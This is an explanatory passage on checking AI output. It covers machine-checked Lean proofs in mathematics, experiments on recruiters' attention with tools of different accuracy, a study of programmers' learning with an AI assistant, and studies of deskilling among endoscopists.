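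Someone who tests an AI once and then trusts it with similar questions has weaker evidence than the single-try scores suggest, because the AI may fail on the next version of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user might reasonably check an answer about a chart more carefully than one about a paragraph. But these questions are designed to be easy for people, who could often see the mistake at once. A low error rate on them is therefore weak evidence of how often AI makes mistakes that only an expert would notice.

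As AI makes fewer errors, skipping a check becomes safer, but checking doesn't get faster. Review time therefore eventually limits the gain from using AI, however good the AI is, as in the estimates by Patwardhan and colleagues. To get past that limit, people have to check less of the output or have machines check it.

Machines already do a lot of the checking in mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field, because no mathematician can personally verify every result. Mathematicians can instead rewrite proofs in Lean so that a computer can check them. Lean also lets people who have never met work on the same proof without having to trust each other's work.

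AI can now also translate mathematics into a form that software can check. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from Axiom. A researcher enters a problem in ordinary language, the AI translates it into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. The tool has solved some open research problems in about 24 hours without human help. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

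This kind of checking can also be cheap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, each of the ten solutions came with a Lean proof, and the computing for all of them cost roughly $2,000.

Even in mathematics, however, much AI output comes without a machine-checkable proof. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% came with proof code. That leaves roughly 400 for people to read or translate into Lean. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a mistake that a proof checker normally catches.

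Other fields have made less progress with automatic checks. A faster AI won't make a company's sales figures arrive any sooner, for example. In terms of the model by Catalini and colleagues, machine checks have almost eliminated the feedback delay for a formal proof but have barely changed it for an investment or a diet. Checking is therefore likely to become easy in some kinds of work and stay scarce in others. Workers' access to good automatic checks could then matter more than their own ability to find errors.

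### What rarer errors do to attention

People may stop looking for errors once they rarely find any. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters gives some evidence, because it included a third tool that was right more than 99% of the time. The table shows estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Tool | Followed its recommendation | Right about the applicant | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
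| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent less time with the 85% tool than with the 75% tool, but about as much as recruiters with no tool. The 85% tool may therefore not have made anyone careless. The 75% tool may have made recruiters more careful, or given them more to puzzle over. Recruiters with the almost perfect tool worked no faster than those with the 85% tool.

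The evidence that the better tool made recruiters less accurate is weak. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two groups, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was still borderline.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right about 85% of the time if they had followed it, but overruling it lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Recruiters with the almost perfect tool knew it was nearly always right, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes. With either tool, recruiters would have done better on this task by paying less attention.

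Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described the 85% tool as performing "very well" and the 75% tool as performing "well", so the wording may have affected how the recruiters behaved. He expects a repeat of the experiment to find the difference in time again, but not the difference in accuracy.

Inattention does more harm when people know something that the AI doesn't. The BCG consultants could have found the right brand by reading the interviews, whereas the recruiters had little to add to a good prediction of someone's mathematical ability. In Dell'Acqua's model, attention matters most with tools of middling quality, because people do the work themselves if a tool is useless, and their inattention does no harm if it is perfect.

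The recruiters worked for only about an hour, which is too short to show what happens to someone who checks AI output for years and finds a mistake once a month, or whether that person could still recognise an error.

### Does using AI wear away the skill?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for explanations or code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding faults in code, reading it and understanding the ideas behind Trio. Checking AI-written code requires all of these skills.

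Programmers who had the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster on the tasks, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Scores differed most on finding faults. According to PPC Land, programmers without AI ran into three times as many errors during the tasks, so they may have learned to find faults by fixing their own.

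Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways people used the assistant. In three of them, people stayed mentally involved, for instance by asking only about concepts or getting code and then checking that they understood it. Average scores for these groups ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or repair the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Those who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but their average score was 39%.

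Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that using AI did not guarantee a lower score. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The 26 people were also split into six groups, so each average comes from only a few programmers.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the difference would last. The researchers also told participants to work as fast as they could, which may have discouraged them from studying the assistant's code. The participants were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the effect on true beginners could be larger or smaller. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* still presents the result as a warning about junior staff who never become skilled, rather than about experts who lose their skills.

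The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

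Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, patients examined without AI after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas. The review found no other direct evidence of such a loss among doctors.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or larger.

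| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was also higher afterwards than before, probably because the doctors who found the most polyps did most of the later examinations. The difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who did each examination.

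The experienced doctors neither gained from AI nor clearly lost anything when it was removed. The confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. A loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Neither study had a group of similar doctors who never used AI, so trainees' normal improvement over two years could hide some harm caused by the tool.

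Both studies measured how well doctors find growths on their own, which is only part of checking. Doctors need that skill to notice growths the AI has missed, but they also have to dismiss its false alarms. Losing unaided skill matters less if the AI is always available and misses very little. Patients could then be better off even as their doctors' own skills decline.

### When do people learn from AI?

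Some people do learn from AI, as the support workers who stayed faster during outages and the clinical officers at Penda seem to have done. Endoscopists may too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better examinations. But it compared only six doctors, using past records, so a few talented trainees could account for the result.

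In each of these cases, the AI added an example or a correction to work people were already doing. The support workers still had to understand each customer's problem, the clinical officers made their own diagnosis before seeing a warning, and the trainee doctors still had to steer the camera and examine the bowel. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution can skip the work of solving the problem, which could explain why the results were different for the programmers who delegated.

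That explanation would also fit the BCG consultants, who produced much better code with ChatGPT but did no better on technical questions afterwards. But nobody has tested it across these kinds of work. Researchers could randomly assign novices to write a first attempt before seeing the AI's version, to check the AI's version, or to work without AI, then test months later how many planted errors each group finds. This would also test Catalini and colleagues' assumption that people don't gain experience by checking. If checking AI output teaches people nearly as much as doing the work, losing routine tasks need not cause a shortage of people who can check that output.
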